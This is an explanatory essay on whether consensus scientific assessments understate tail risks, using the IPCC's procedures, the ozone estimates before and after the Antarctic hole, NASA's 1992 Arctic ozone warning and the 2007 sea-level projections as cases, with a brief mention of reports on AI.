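# Do consensus scientific assessments understate extreme risks? The IPCC's record and what it implies for reports on AI

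## How IPCC reports are written, and four ways a report can understate a risk

A scientific assessment is a report for governments in which appointed experts judge the published research on a question without doing new research. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that published its First Assessment Report in 1990 and its Sixth in parts between 2021 and 2023. These reports have informed every major UN climate agreement of the past three decades, according to the news investigation *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), and governments also use them to plan their own responses.

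Some critics argue that a report of what hundreds of experts can agree on will understate outcomes that are unlikely but severe, while others have long accused climate scientists of alarmism. The usual example of understatement is the sea-level range in the Fourth Assessment Report (2007), which left out a possible acceleration of ice flow. *Climate change prediction* (2012) called the general tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Conservatism here means a tendency to err toward the less alarming conclusion, with no political sense. Tail risk means the chance of outcomes far beyond the central estimate, here on the harmful side. The complaint also matters for artificial intelligence, because governments now commission similar reports on it.

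### From nomination to approval

The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments (IPCC 2026). Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III covers ways to limit warming. Each group writes a volume every five to seven years, and a Synthesis Report then combines the three. Ice, sea level and ocean currents fall mainly under Working Group I, so most of the dispute over conservatism concerns its volumes.

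Governments and observer organisations nominate experts as authors. The Bureau, made up of the panel's elected officers, chooses among them and may add people it knows from their publications. The IPCC (2024) reports 743 authors and editors from about 2,827 nominations for the Sixth Assessment Report. In its written procedures, the IPCC (2013) asks for teams that mix scientific views, world regions, women and men, and newcomers and veterans of earlier reports. These criteria do not include a candidate's record as a forecaster.

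IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed papers, and only from papers that meet a deadline. For the Sixth Assessment Report, a journal had to accept a paper roughly one to three months before the authors finished their final draft (IPCC, 2024). Jim Skea, the panel's chair, said in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029* that later assessments can consider papers that miss a cut-off. That can take years, because reports are five to seven years apart. The delay matters little in a slow-moving field, but where observations are changing quickly, a report can be out of date on the day it appears.

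Governments disagree about how much time to allow. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China want a longer schedule for the Seventh Assessment Report, arguing that researchers in poorer countries struggle to publish in time. Other governments want it finished before the UN climate talks of November 2028. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the panel postponed the decision again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

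Drafts go through three rounds of comment. Outside experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft and an early version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that governments later approve. Finally, governments send written comments on the final draft of that summary. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. Reviewers of the Sixth Assessment Report sent 206,478 comments, 78,007 of them on the Working Group I volume.

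IPCC procedures also require authors to record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. A high outlying estimate of ice loss, if valid, therefore belongs in the report. The authors can meet this requirement with a paragraph deep in a chapter, though, which few ministers will read.

In the last step, delegates of the member governments go through the summary line by line until they agree on it, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. They only "accept" the underlying chapters, which means endorsing them as balanced without debating each line. The IPCC (2024) describes the scientists' participation as the safeguard, since any change to the summary has to be consistent with the chapters. That rule stops governments from adding a claim that the chapters contradict, but it does much less to stop them from dropping a claim that the chapters support,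 because the summary is still consistent with the chapters without it. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions, describes the summary as the IPCC's most circulated product, whose sentences end up in ministers' speeches and press coverage.

### What "likely" promises

IPCC authors express how sure they are on two scales, likelihood and confidence. In the Fourth Assessment Report, Working Group I relied mostly on likelihood, while Working Group II used a mix of both (IPCC, *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, 2010). To make the working groups more consistent, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave each likelihood word a fixed meaning.

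| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is a judgment about the evidence for a finding, not about how likely an event is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about the finding as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", none of which corresponds to a percentage.

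The rules for choosing between the scales affect how reports present tail risks. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to give an event a probability only when their confidence is high or very high. Where the processes behind a quantity are poorly known, they recommend giving neither a probability nor a confidence level, and describing the evidence in words instead. Reports will therefore tend to describe poorly understood dangers in words, next to better-understood matters that come with numbers. The same note also encourages authors to report on the tails, with figures where possible, because risk depends on consequence as well as probability. The two pieces of advice conflict when nobody understands the tail. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports criticism that the Fifth Assessment Report applied the scales inconsistently despite the note.

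The same likely range can be consistent with very different chances of a higher outcome. Suppose a report gives a likely range of 0.5 to 1.0 m for sea level rise by 2100. "Likely" means at least a 66% chance that the true figure falls inside the range, so there may be as much as a 34% chance that it falls outside. If the authors think that 34% is split evenly between the two sides, the chance of more than 1.0 m is 17%. If they think nearly all of it is on the high side, the chance approaches one in three. If they are much more confident in the range than "likely" requires, the chance may be only a few percent.

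The range also doesn't show how far above 1.0 m the sea might rise. Suppose two teams each put a 17% chance on a rise above 1.0 m and a 17% chance on a rise below 0.5 m. The first team's probabilities follow a symmetrical bell curve (a normal distribution), which gives a 1% chance of more than 1.36 m. The second team's follow a curve with a longer upper tail (a lognormal distribution), which gives a 1% chance of more than 1.65 m. Both teams would report the same likely range, though their 1% estimates differ by nearly 30 cm.

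Suppose a coastal planner reads 1.0 m as the maximum possible rise and builds a wall to match. On the even split, the planner has unknowingly accepted a one-in-six chance that the wall is too low. Other towns that misread the figure the same way face the same risk at the same time, because a higher global sea level would affect them all. The mistake is easy to make because a range has a top number, and "likely" sounds in ordinary speech like a polite hedge around it.

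### What raises the sea

Sea level rises because seawater expands as it warms and because meltwater from glaciers outside the polar ice sheets drains into the sea. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica also contribute in two ways, which scientists calculate separately. The first is surface mass balance, which is the snow an ice sheet gains minus the ice it loses by melting and evaporation at its surface. The second is dynamic ice loss, which is the ice lost because glaciers flow faster into the sea.

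Dynamic ice loss is the harder of the two to project. Floating ice shelves at the coast can hold back the glaciers behind them. When a shelf breaks up, the glaciers speed up, as they did on the Antarctic Peninsula after the Larsen B shelf collapsed. Most of West Antarctica's inland ice also rests on ground below sea level, so ice that thins enough will float, lose its friction with the bed and let more ice through. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* (2007) described this feedback and noted that it is difficult to model numerically.

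### Four different faults

People who call an assessment "too conservative" may have any of four faults in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

The central estimate may be too low. In the invented example the middle of the range is 0.75 m, but perhaps a fair reading of the literature would have given 0.9 m. To show this kind of error, a critic needs many past projections and the measurements that followed. Sound central estimates should be too high about as often as they are too low, so ten independent estimates would all be too low by chance about once in a thousand times. The test is weaker in practice. Each projection assumes a path of emissions, which the critic has to compare with the actual path. Projections from one report also share models and authors, so ten of them may amount to two or three independent trials.

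A range can be too narrow for its stated probability even when its centre is right. To test for this, a critic has to count how often outcomes fell inside the ranges. "Likely" ranges should hold at least 66% of the time, so three misses in ten are acceptable. If the true rate were 66%, seven or more misses in ten independent cases would occur only about 2% of the time. Overly narrow ranges understate the chance of both pleasant and unpleasant surprises, so they are not conservative in the strict sense, but they can still leave someone who relies on them to build a sea wall underprotected.

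There is some reason to expect committees to give ranges that are too narrow. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, that estimates tend to stay anchored to earlier values, and that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not understanding a system. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. Where authors do so, a critic could compare the private estimates with the published range without waiting decades for the outcome.

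A report may also give a number that leaves out a process its writers knew about. Readers can detect this on the day of publication by comparing the processes discussed in the chapters with those included in the number. The 2007 report stated that the ice-sheet models lacked some of the processes behind the rapid thinning then under way at the ice sheets' margins. Such an omission may be honest. To show that it also understated the risk, a critic has to estimate the size and direction of the missing term, because some processes, such as added snowfall on Antarctica, would lower the total sea-level rise.

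The IPCC's protocol for correcting errors applies only to mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote, and it excludes anything learned after the literature cut-off. That standard is fair for judging authors but less useful for judging the institution, because authors who did everything right can still give planners a figure that newer work has already superseded.

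The last way a report can understate a risk is through muted wording, when the chapters contain the right finding but the summary softens or omits it. Anyone can check for this, because the IPCC publishes the first two drafts of each report with the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, and the summary can be compared with its chapter. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* gives a second-hand account of one case from the approval of the latest Synthesis Report. Finland wanted a line naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia resisted, and the line did not appear. The line concerned causes rather than extreme outcomes, so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not show that approval softens statements about extreme risks. Softer wording can also be more accurate, so a critic has to check it against the chapter. Comparing drafts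 will not reveal what cautious authors never wrote down.

A single outcome is weak evidence about a central estimate or a range, and usually even weaker evidence about a tail estimate. Suppose the report puts the chance of a sea level rise above 1.3 m at 5%, and a rival group puts it at 20%. If the sea rises by 1.4 m, that result is four times as probable on the rival's estimate as on the report's. This is a reason to lean toward the rival but not proof, because things with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. If the rise stays below 1.3 m, as both groups expect, the result favours the report by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.95 / 0.80). One outcome can be strong evidence against a tail estimate only if the estimate is close to zero. If the report had called a rise above 1.3 m exceptionally unlikely, at 1% or less, a 1.4 m rise would favour the rival by a factor of at least 20.

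If assessors had given a 5% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, and someone had recorded how many happened, the count would help show how accurate such estimates are. Sea level in 2100 will have only one outcome, and it will come too late for anyone choosing the height of a sea wall now. Critics of a tail estimate therefore have to argue from which processes it includes and how wide a range the same experts would have given if asked one at a time.

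## Ozone: the estimates before the Antarctic hole, and the Arctic warning of 1992

Ozone estimates could be checked much sooner than climate projections for 2100. Between 1976 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much of the ozone layer chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would eventually destroy. All four left out the chemical reactions that were by then opening a hole over Antarctica. British scientists reported the hole fifteen months after the last estimate.

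CFCs were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer. The Academy's figures had legal weight in the United States because a 1977 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to rely on the Academy for advice on the state of the science, according to UNEP's *Effect of CFCs on the Atmosphere* (1985).

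### Four estimates in eight years

| Academy report | Eventual loss of global ozone if CFC use continued |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5%, half of it within 30 years |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Most of the changes in the estimates came from new laboratory measurements. In 1977 chemists found that one reaction in the models, between nitric oxide and the hydroperoxyl radical (HO₂), runs far faster than they had assumed. It produces hydroxyl (OH), which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, a compound in which chlorine does not destroy ozone. More hydroxyl therefore meant more ozone-destroying chlorine, and the calculated loss rose. Later measurements showed that other reactions remove hydroxyl faster than the models had allowed, and the calculated loss fell again. By 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might even increase, as Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) pointed out in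 an attack on the whole series of predictions. Other gases then building up, such as carbon dioxide and methane, tend to raise ozone.

These revisions made a large difference to the expected number of skin cancers. The 1982 report estimated 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases for every 1% of ozone lost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). If cases rise in proportion, the loss estimated in 1979 would cause roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, and a 3% loss would cause 36,000 to 90,000.

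The 1979 panel more than doubled its predecessor's figure, so it is hard to see a reluctance to alarm in this sequence. The ranges do look too narrow, since those of 1982 and 1984 do not overlap. Earlier, *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) had reported the 16.5% figure alongside a British government report's warning that such estimates were of doubtful significance because ozone depletion was poorly understood.

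### The hole over Halley Bay

In 1982 a British Antarctic Survey team under Joseph Farman found ozone losses above 20% at its Halley Bay station. Models had predicted a slow decline, and Farman at first distrusted his own data. He spent two more years checking, and wrote to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to ask whether its satellite showed the same losses. He got no reply, according to NASA's history of its ozone research (NASA 2023). His May 1985 paper in *Nature* reported a loss of about 30% since 1957 and attributed it to CFCs.

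NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been passing over Antarctica the whole time. According to a well-known story, NASA's software automatically threw out the low readings; the letter *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) repeats this as hearsay. According to NASA's history, the Goddard scientists had taken the odd readings for errors. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, disputes the standard account. By December 1984 the satellite team trusted the low values enough to submit an abstract on them for a conference the following August, but Farman's paper came out first, so NASA's delay was a matter of months. Still, both groups at first doubted their low readings because they disagreed with the models, and readings that agreed would have faced less scrutiny.

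The models lacked a surface for the chemistry to happen on. They covered reactions between molecules of gas, and in the gas phase most stratospheric chlorine sits in two compounds that leave ozone alone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the polar winter, where the stratosphere falls below about −78°C, thin clouds of ice particles form. Physics Today's *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992) explained what follows. On the particles the two compounds react with each other:

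HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays frozen in the cloud, and with it the nitrogen that could have bound the chlorine up again. When the sun returns, light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, and a cycle starts:

- 2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂
- ClO + ClO → ClOOCl
- ClOOCl + light → 2 Cl + O₂

Each turn of the cycle converts two molecules of ozone (O₃) into three of ordinary oxygen and frees both chlorine atoms to repeat the process. Chlorine monoxide (ClO), the intermediate compound, is therefore the substance to look for when checking whether ozone is at risk.

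A model with only gas-phase reactions will not produce a hole like Antarctica's, however well chemists measure the reaction rates or however wide a range modelers put around them. Nobody had predicted the mechanism behind the hole before its discovery, so modelers did not leave it out from caution. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) opens with Nassim Taleb's "black swan", an improbable event that arrives without warning. The hole was improbable only relative to the models, since it came back spring after spring given that much chlorine and cold.

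The next assessment is harder to excuse because it appeared in January 1986, eight months after Farman's paper. Robert Watson, who ran NASA's upper-atmosphere research, had merged several competing national assessments into one international report with about 150 contributors. It projected a global loss of 5–8% by the end of the 21st century and up to 14% near the poles, although Farman had already reported about twice that polar loss. The report mentioned Antarctica and raised the possibility that the hole was an early warning, but its projections came from models that could not reproduce the hole. In the contributors' defence, many scientists still thought that the weather explained it.

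Two expeditions settled the cause of the Antarctic hole. In 1987, measurements from a converted spy plane in the Antarctic stratosphere showed that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose. Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol that September, before the final analysis was finished. It called for a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000, and they agreed to amend it if new evidence warranted. The measured hole had influenced the negotiators more than any projection of global ozone loss.

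Scientists also disputed whether ozone was declining outside Antarctica. In 1981 Donald Heath, who worked on NASA's satellite data, told the EPA that the global loss was 1%. The agency called his view "mildly suggestive", and he let the matter drop, though he still believed it. In 1987 he told Congress that the loss had reached 4% in seven years, and Watson contradicted him. Watson then set up the Ozone Trends Panel, about 100 scientists from several countries, to check the records. In March 1988 the panel found that Heath's instruments had degraded, which justified Watson's doubts about the figure. But ground stations showed losses of 1.7–3% in the Northern Hemisphere, so Heath was right that ozone was declining. According to NASA's history, the UN modelled the IPCC, founded that year, on this panel.

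Satellite data later showed that global ozone had fallen by 3% between 1978 and 1990, as Physics Today reported. That was already within the range that the Academy's 1984 report had given for the eventual loss. At that rate, the loss would reach nearly 8% in 30 years. This matches the 1979 estimate, but only by coincidence, because the 1979 models lacked the particle reactions that scientists later needed to explain the observed losses. Nobody can fully test the estimates, because the treaty cut the emissions they all assumed.

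### The warning of February 1992

By the late 1980s the obvious worry was a second hole over the Arctic, much closer to large populations. A hole looked less likely there than over Antarctica. The northern polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates polar air in winter, is weaker and less cold, and polar stratospheric clouds usually cover about half as much area as in the south, according to NASA's *1991/1992 Arctic TOMS and MERRA Ozone*. A 1989 expedition found the same disturbed chemistry in the Arctic but no clear loss of ozone.

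A second expedition began in October 1991. On 11 January 1992 a new satellite detected high levels of chlorine monoxide over northern latitudes that included London, Moscow and Amsterdam. On 20 January a research plane flying from Maine measured 1.5 parts per billion, a record for either pole and about 75 times the normal summer level at mid-latitudes. Where levels were highest, chlorine could destroy about 1% of the ozone a day, which would remove about a quarter of it in a month.

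At the start of February the expedition's leaders argued about whether to say anything before the campaign ended two months later. Participants in an earlier expedition had agreed to keep anything they were still arguing about out of press releases and testimony. This time NASA dropped the rule. On 3 February Michael Kurylo, the project manager, and James Anderson, its chief scientist, told reporters that an Arctic hole was "increasingly likely" and that ozone could fall by 30% by March. Time's *The Ozone Vanishes and Not Just Over the South Pole* (1992) put the possible loss in some regions at 40%. Anderson told the magazine that only a rapid break-up of the vortex could still prevent a hole, and that if none formed that spring, one would almost certainly appear within a few years.

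Within days, the Senate voted 96–0 for a faster phase-out of CFCs. Senator Al Gore spoke of an ozone hole over Kennebunkport, where President George H. W. Bush had his summer home, though NASA had not forecast one. On 11 February Bush ordered American manufacturers to end nearly all CFC production by the end of 1995, four to five years ahead of the treaty's deadline.

No Arctic hole appeared. According to *Ozone Destroying Chlorine Exist Longer This Year Than Last* (1993), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the stratosphere warmed in late January and chlorine monoxide then declined. So the warming that prevented the hole had begun before the press conference. JPL's *UARS Shows High Ozone Depletion Over Populated Area* (1992) offered editors a chlorine map with the warning, but the map dated from 11 January. Because of its orbit, the satellite could not view the vortex again until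 February, and by then chlorine monoxide had dropped below 1 part per billion. Meteorologists at NASA and at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, said afterwards that the atmospheric chemists had ignored their dissent.

On 30 April the team announced that no hole had formed. The winter had been unusually short, with temperatures low enough for the clouds to form, on and off, over a period of 39 days, compared with 68 in an average year. The Arctic had still lost about 20% of its ozone at altitudes of 16 to 17 km, and the scientists warned that a colder winter would very likely bring a larger loss.

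The press and some scientists criticised NASA harshly. A *Washington Times* column headlined "NASA Cries Wolf on Ozone" said Kurylo had "breathlessly" sounded an alarm, and the *Wall Street Journal* called the reversal another blow to the agency's credibility. Melvyn Shapiro of NOAA spoke of "Chicken Little research" done for money, and later apologised after colleagues at NOAA demanded it. David Hofmann, also of NOAA, said NASA should have mentioned that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo might have made the year exceptional. The expedition found no evidence that the volcano had much effect on the Arctic, though its effect further south remained unclear.

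That spring, a NASA spokesman said that the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". *Climate change prediction* treats this remark as a sign of renewed caution after the false alarm. According to NASA's history, it had a narrower meaning: some team members wanted an interim update with the newer, more reassuring data, and NASA refused. The refusal delayed a correction of the alarm, so it is poor evidence that the agency had resolved to hold back future warnings.

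It is difficult to say how wrong the forecast was, because NASA attached no probability to "increasingly likely" and did not say how much loss would count as a hole. If the team had privately put the chance at 50%, a miss would be unremarkable. The next winter stayed cold through February, and JPL's scientists still saw no obvious hole. In a later spring, Arctic ozone fell 40% below its 1979–82 average, according to Associated Press' *Ozone measurements reach all time low*. Then in the winter of 2010–11, a long spell of extreme cold led to the lowest Arctic ozone levels recorded up to then, comparable to the hole in some Antarctic years. Michelle Santee of JPL, in The Arctic Institute's *NASA Discovers Significant Ozone Hole Over The Arctic*, traced the damage to CFCs left over from the 20th century. The 1992 team was right about the chemistry but expected the hole too soon. Anderson's "within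 a few years" was correct only if the earlier 40% loss counts as a hole.

One research team issued the false alarm at a press conference, in the middle of its fieldwork and over internal objections, so the alarm is not evidence about assessments themselves. If anything, it supports the consensus rule that NASA had dropped.

### Two interviews in 2009

Many ozone scientists went on to work on climate assessments, and Keynyn Brysse, who co-wrote *Climate change prediction*, asked some of them about that work. Jonathan Shanklin, a co-author of Farman's 1985 paper, said that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle", meaning that people stop believing those who raise the alarm too often. He also said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios had been worse than the figures in the report. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to the Second and Third Assessment Reports,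 said that each IPCC report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

Neither man, as quoted, mentioned 1992. Harris pointed instead to the treatment of Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report's chapter attributing warming to human activity. Harris said that industry had "absolutely vilified" Santer and that this had made later authors more careful. The link between NASA's embarrassment and the IPCC's caution is therefore the paper's own inference. It is plausible, since the same community lived through both, but it rests on two people's recollections, and the paper names an IPCC role only for Harris.

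Brysse and her co-authors add that they know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for too little drama. NASA had, however, been embarrassed in 1985, when a small British team found the hole first and Watson demanded to know why his colleagues had missed it. That embarrassment was mostly internal and passed quickly once NASA's satellite pictures of the hole reached the evening news. The 1992 criticism was public and named an individual, but it did not end careers. Kurylo was still managing the research programme in 1997, and Watson, who had led it until shortly before the warning, moved to a White House post in 1993.

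Shanklin's remark about best guesses is the more useful of the two because it can be tested. If authors expected worse than they published, experts who answer individually, with no shared text to defend, should give higher figures than the reports do.

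## The 2007 IPCC report and the ice sheets

The chemists who left particle reactions out of their ozone models did not know how much those reactions mattered, but the IPCC scientists who projected sea level for the Fourth Assessment Report (2007) knew that something was missing. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had begun to speed up in ways that ice-sheet models could not reproduce, and the scientists still had to publish a projection. They held ice flow at its recent rate and left out any change in that rate. This is a smaller omission than leaving out ice flow entirely, as the usual account says they did, and it is easier to miss.

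### Why the 2001 report was reassuring

West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by 5 to 6 m. Models from the 1970s suggested that this ice could drain quickly once the floating shelves in front of it weakened, but by 2001 that worry had eased. The IPCC's *Working Group I* volume of that year cited measurements on one large ice stream (a fast-flowing band of ice within the sheet) that showed no sign of the neighbouring shelf holding it back. Warm air had recently broken up smaller shelves on the Antarctic Peninsula, but according to the volume, the main West Antarctic shelves would need a further 10°C of warming before the same thing threatened them. It described major ice loss from West Antarctica this century as "very unlikely", which meant a chance of 1–10% in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2001.

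Two expert panels had already estimated the risk. The newer one, in a study by Vaughan and Spouge, gave West Antarctica a 2% chance of collapsing within 100 years, where "collapse" meant adding at least 10 mm a year to sea level. It also gave a 5% chance that West Antarctica would add more than 0.5 m by 2100. An earlier American panel had given a 5% chance to a rise of more than 0.16 m. Each panel also gave a 5% chance to a fall in sea level roughly as large as its figure for the rise.

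In 2001 the IPCC projected a global sea-level rise of 0.09 to 0.88 m between 1990 and 2100, with a central value of 0.48 m. It stated that this range did not allow for changes in West Antarctic ice flow, although the range in the Second Assessment Report had. So part of the omission that made the 2007 report notorious was already there in 2001. The newer panel had given a 5% chance to a half-metre contribution from West Antarctica, which would raise the central value to 0.98 m, above the top of the IPCC's range.

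### The glaciers speed up

The Larsen B ice shelf broke up within weeks in early 2002, and the glaciers behind it then sped up, which showed that this shelf, at least, had been holding ice back. In Greenland, Jakobshavn Glacier sped up after it lost its floating tongue. On the Amundsen Sea coast of West Antarctica, Pine Island and Thwaites glaciers sped up within a few years, and the change reached about 150 km inland. Seawater was thinning the shelves there from below, so the 10°C margin of air warming that the 2001 report had relied on did not protect them.

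IPCC (2007) concluded that this evidence had reopened the possibility of larger changes than the continental ice-sheet models projected. It did not repeat the "very unlikely" judgment or replace it with another probability.

They also had reasons for doubt. Nobody had shown that human-caused warming was behind the changes on the Amundsen coast, which might have come from natural variation in the winds around Antarctica. In model experiments, Pine Island Glacier sped up after a sudden loss of friction at its front, but its contribution to sea level dwindled over a few decades as it settled into a new balance. Most West Antarctic ice drains through streams that feed the two largest ice shelves, where the ice was thickening or near balance. Jonathan Gregory, a meteorologist at the University of Reading and one of the authors, told Scienceline (*The Iceflow Cometh*, 2007) that some scientists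 suspected "transient effects". He expected slow changes because ice sheets take centuries to melt.

The 2007 IPCC report gives two rough upper limits on how much Antarctica could raise sea level. The first assumes that every fast-flowing area that drains straight into the sea, or through a small ice shelf, thins by 2 m a year, as the faster parts of the Amundsen coast were doing. Sea level would then rise by about 1.5 mm a year, or 15 cm in a century, which the report calls an indicative upper limit for the 21st century. Elsewhere, the report calculates that rapid discharge from all the existing Antarctic ice streams could raise sea level by at most about 0.6 m. A larger rise from discharge would require new streams to form in ice that now moves slowly. Neither figure appears in the Summary for Policymakers.

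### How the authors built the range

The summary gave a range of sea-level rise for each of the IPCC's six standard scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. The rise is smallest under B1 and largest under A1FI, the warmest scenario. The middle column of the table below shows these ranges. The figures in the last column appeared only in the underlying chapter (IPCC, 2007).

| Scenario | Sea level rise by 2090–2099 (m, relative to 1980–1999) | Further rise if ice flow speeds up with warming (m) |
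|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.18–0.38 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| A1T | 0.20–0.45 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| B2 | 0.20–0.43 | 0.00 to 0.11 |
| A1B | 0.21–0.48 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| A2 | 0.23–0.51 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| A1FI | 0.26–0.59 | −0.01 to 0.17 |

The report's sea level ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model results. They are easy to mistake for "likely" ranges, but the IPCC said it could not assess their likelihood as it had for temperature, partly because the uncertainties in the methods for projecting land ice were poorly understood.

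Stefan Rahmstorf (2007), in *The IPCC sea level numbers*, rebuilt the best estimate for A1FI from its parts. Rahmstorf, a climate scientist at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, had attended the session in Paris that approved the summary, as a member of the German delegation. Expanding seawater contributes 28 cm and glaciers outside the two ice sheets add 12 cm. The surface mass balance of the ice sheets takes away 3 cm, because the models had Antarctica gaining more from snowfall than Greenland lost by melting. Ice flow adds 3 cm back:

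28 + 12 − 3 + 3 = 40 cm

In the warmest scenario, then, the two ice sheets together contribute nothing. News reports gave 43 cm, the midpoint of the range, as the central figure. The midpoint is higher than the sum because some of the uncertainties extend further upward than downward.

The 3 cm for ice flow came from observations. The IPCC added Antarctica's contribution to sea level in 1993–2003 to half of Greenland's, which gave 0.32 mm a year. It treated this as the effect of the recent speed-up in ice flow and assumed the rate would stay the same for 110 years (0.32 × 110 ≈ 35 mm).

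They also tried two other assumptions. If the speed-up was a short-term adjustment that would fade over about a century, the total would drop by 2 cm. If ice flow kept pace with warming, the IPCC authors calculated its contribution with a simple rule:

rate = 0.32 mm per year × T / 0.63

T is the warming since the late 19th century, which averaged 0.63°C in 1993–2003. At 4°C, faster flow would add about 2 mm a year to sea level. If warming rose steadily from 0.63°C to 4°C over a century, ice flow would add about 12 cm in total, compared with about 3 cm at a constant rate. The observed rate was uncertain by ±0.35 mm a year, which is more than the rate itself, so the upper end of the calculation is higher. The IPCC estimated that faster flow would raise the tops of its projected ranges by 10 to 20 cm.

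The IPCC wrote that it could not judge how likely any of the three assumptions was, but it included only the constant rate in the summary's table. In the text below the table, it mentioned the 10 to 20 cm and wrote that "larger values cannot be excluded". It also said it understood these effects too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound for sea level rise. It again gave neither in its Synthesis Report in November, as Carbon Commentary's *The 2007 IPCC synthesis report* (2007) noted.

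### Why 88 cm did not shrink to 59 cm

The IPCC's upper figure for sea level rise fell from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm in 2007. Many journalists reported this as a cut to its worst case, but the two figures measure different things, and Rahmstorf explained most of the gap. The 88 cm included 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice, part of it for ice flow in Greenland. Without that allowance, the 2001 range ended at 70 cm. The 2001 projections ran to 2100, about five years longer than the 2007 projections, which ran to the average of 2090–2099. Adjusting for this lowers the 70 cm to 65 cm. The 2001 report also gave a 95% range, while the 2007 report gave a 90% range. A 90% range from the 2001 models would have ended at about 62 cm, 3 cm above the 2007 figure.

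A change in the statistics also narrowed the range for each scenario. Total sea level rise is a sum of uncertain parts, and its range is wider if the errors in those parts are correlated. If two parts are each uncertain by ±10 cm, the total is uncertain by ±20 cm when their errors are perfectly correlated, but by only about ±14 cm when the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. The 2001 method had in effect assumed that errors in the land-ice models were correlated with errors in temperature. The 2007 report treated them as independent, which is easy to defend, since most of the uncertainty about land ice came from the ice models themselves.

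The expected sea-level rise had hardly changed. For each scenario, the midpoint of the 2007 range was within 10% of the 2001 average for the same decade, and the authors told the delegates in Paris that the new central estimates were slightly higher on a like-for-like basis. Some delegates asked for a direct comparison in the summary. The participants decided that a detailed one would be too complicated and included two sentences instead.

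Glaciologists trusted their models of ice flow less in 2007 than in 2001, yet the 2007 summary gave a narrower range for sea-level rise, with a lower upper end. A reader who compared only the numbers would have concluded that scientists had become more confident about the worst case.

### Four options

*Climate change prediction*, the paper that proposed the idea of "least drama", lists four options that the IPCC authors had. They could have used the existing ice-sheet models and explained their limits, made several rough estimates by simpler methods and printed them all, or presented their total as a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, which was to calculate the parts they could model reasonably well, add a constant for ice flow, and describe the rest in words.

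According to *Climate change prediction*, the authors considered using the rough estimates but decided against it, partly because the research behind them was just emerging and had not yet passed peer review. They also considered calling their total a lower bound, but that would have been hard to defend because they thought the contribution from ice flow might also fade. Several authors, including Gregory, Richard Alley and Working Group I co-chair Susan Solomon, told interviewers that the decision was the best judgment possible at the time.

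The paper describes the authors' choice as "inherently less alarming than the available alternatives". It was less alarming than the rough estimates and the lower bound. But the authors also added 3 cm to the total because the existing ice-sheet models did not reproduce the recent speed-up. If they had wanted the least alarming figure, they could have taken the models at face value and left out the 3 cm.

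The German delegation proposed leaving them out. Rahmstorf thought that sea level might rise much more than 59 cm, but he objected to how the IPCC had built the table. It had added a guess about future ice flow to much more reliable figures for expansion and glaciers. It had based the guess's margin of error on the uncertainty in the 1993–2003 measurements, which is no guide to how ice flow may change. The table then showed only the combined range. Rahmstorf wrote that he doubted he would have got away with this in a first-semester physics assignment.

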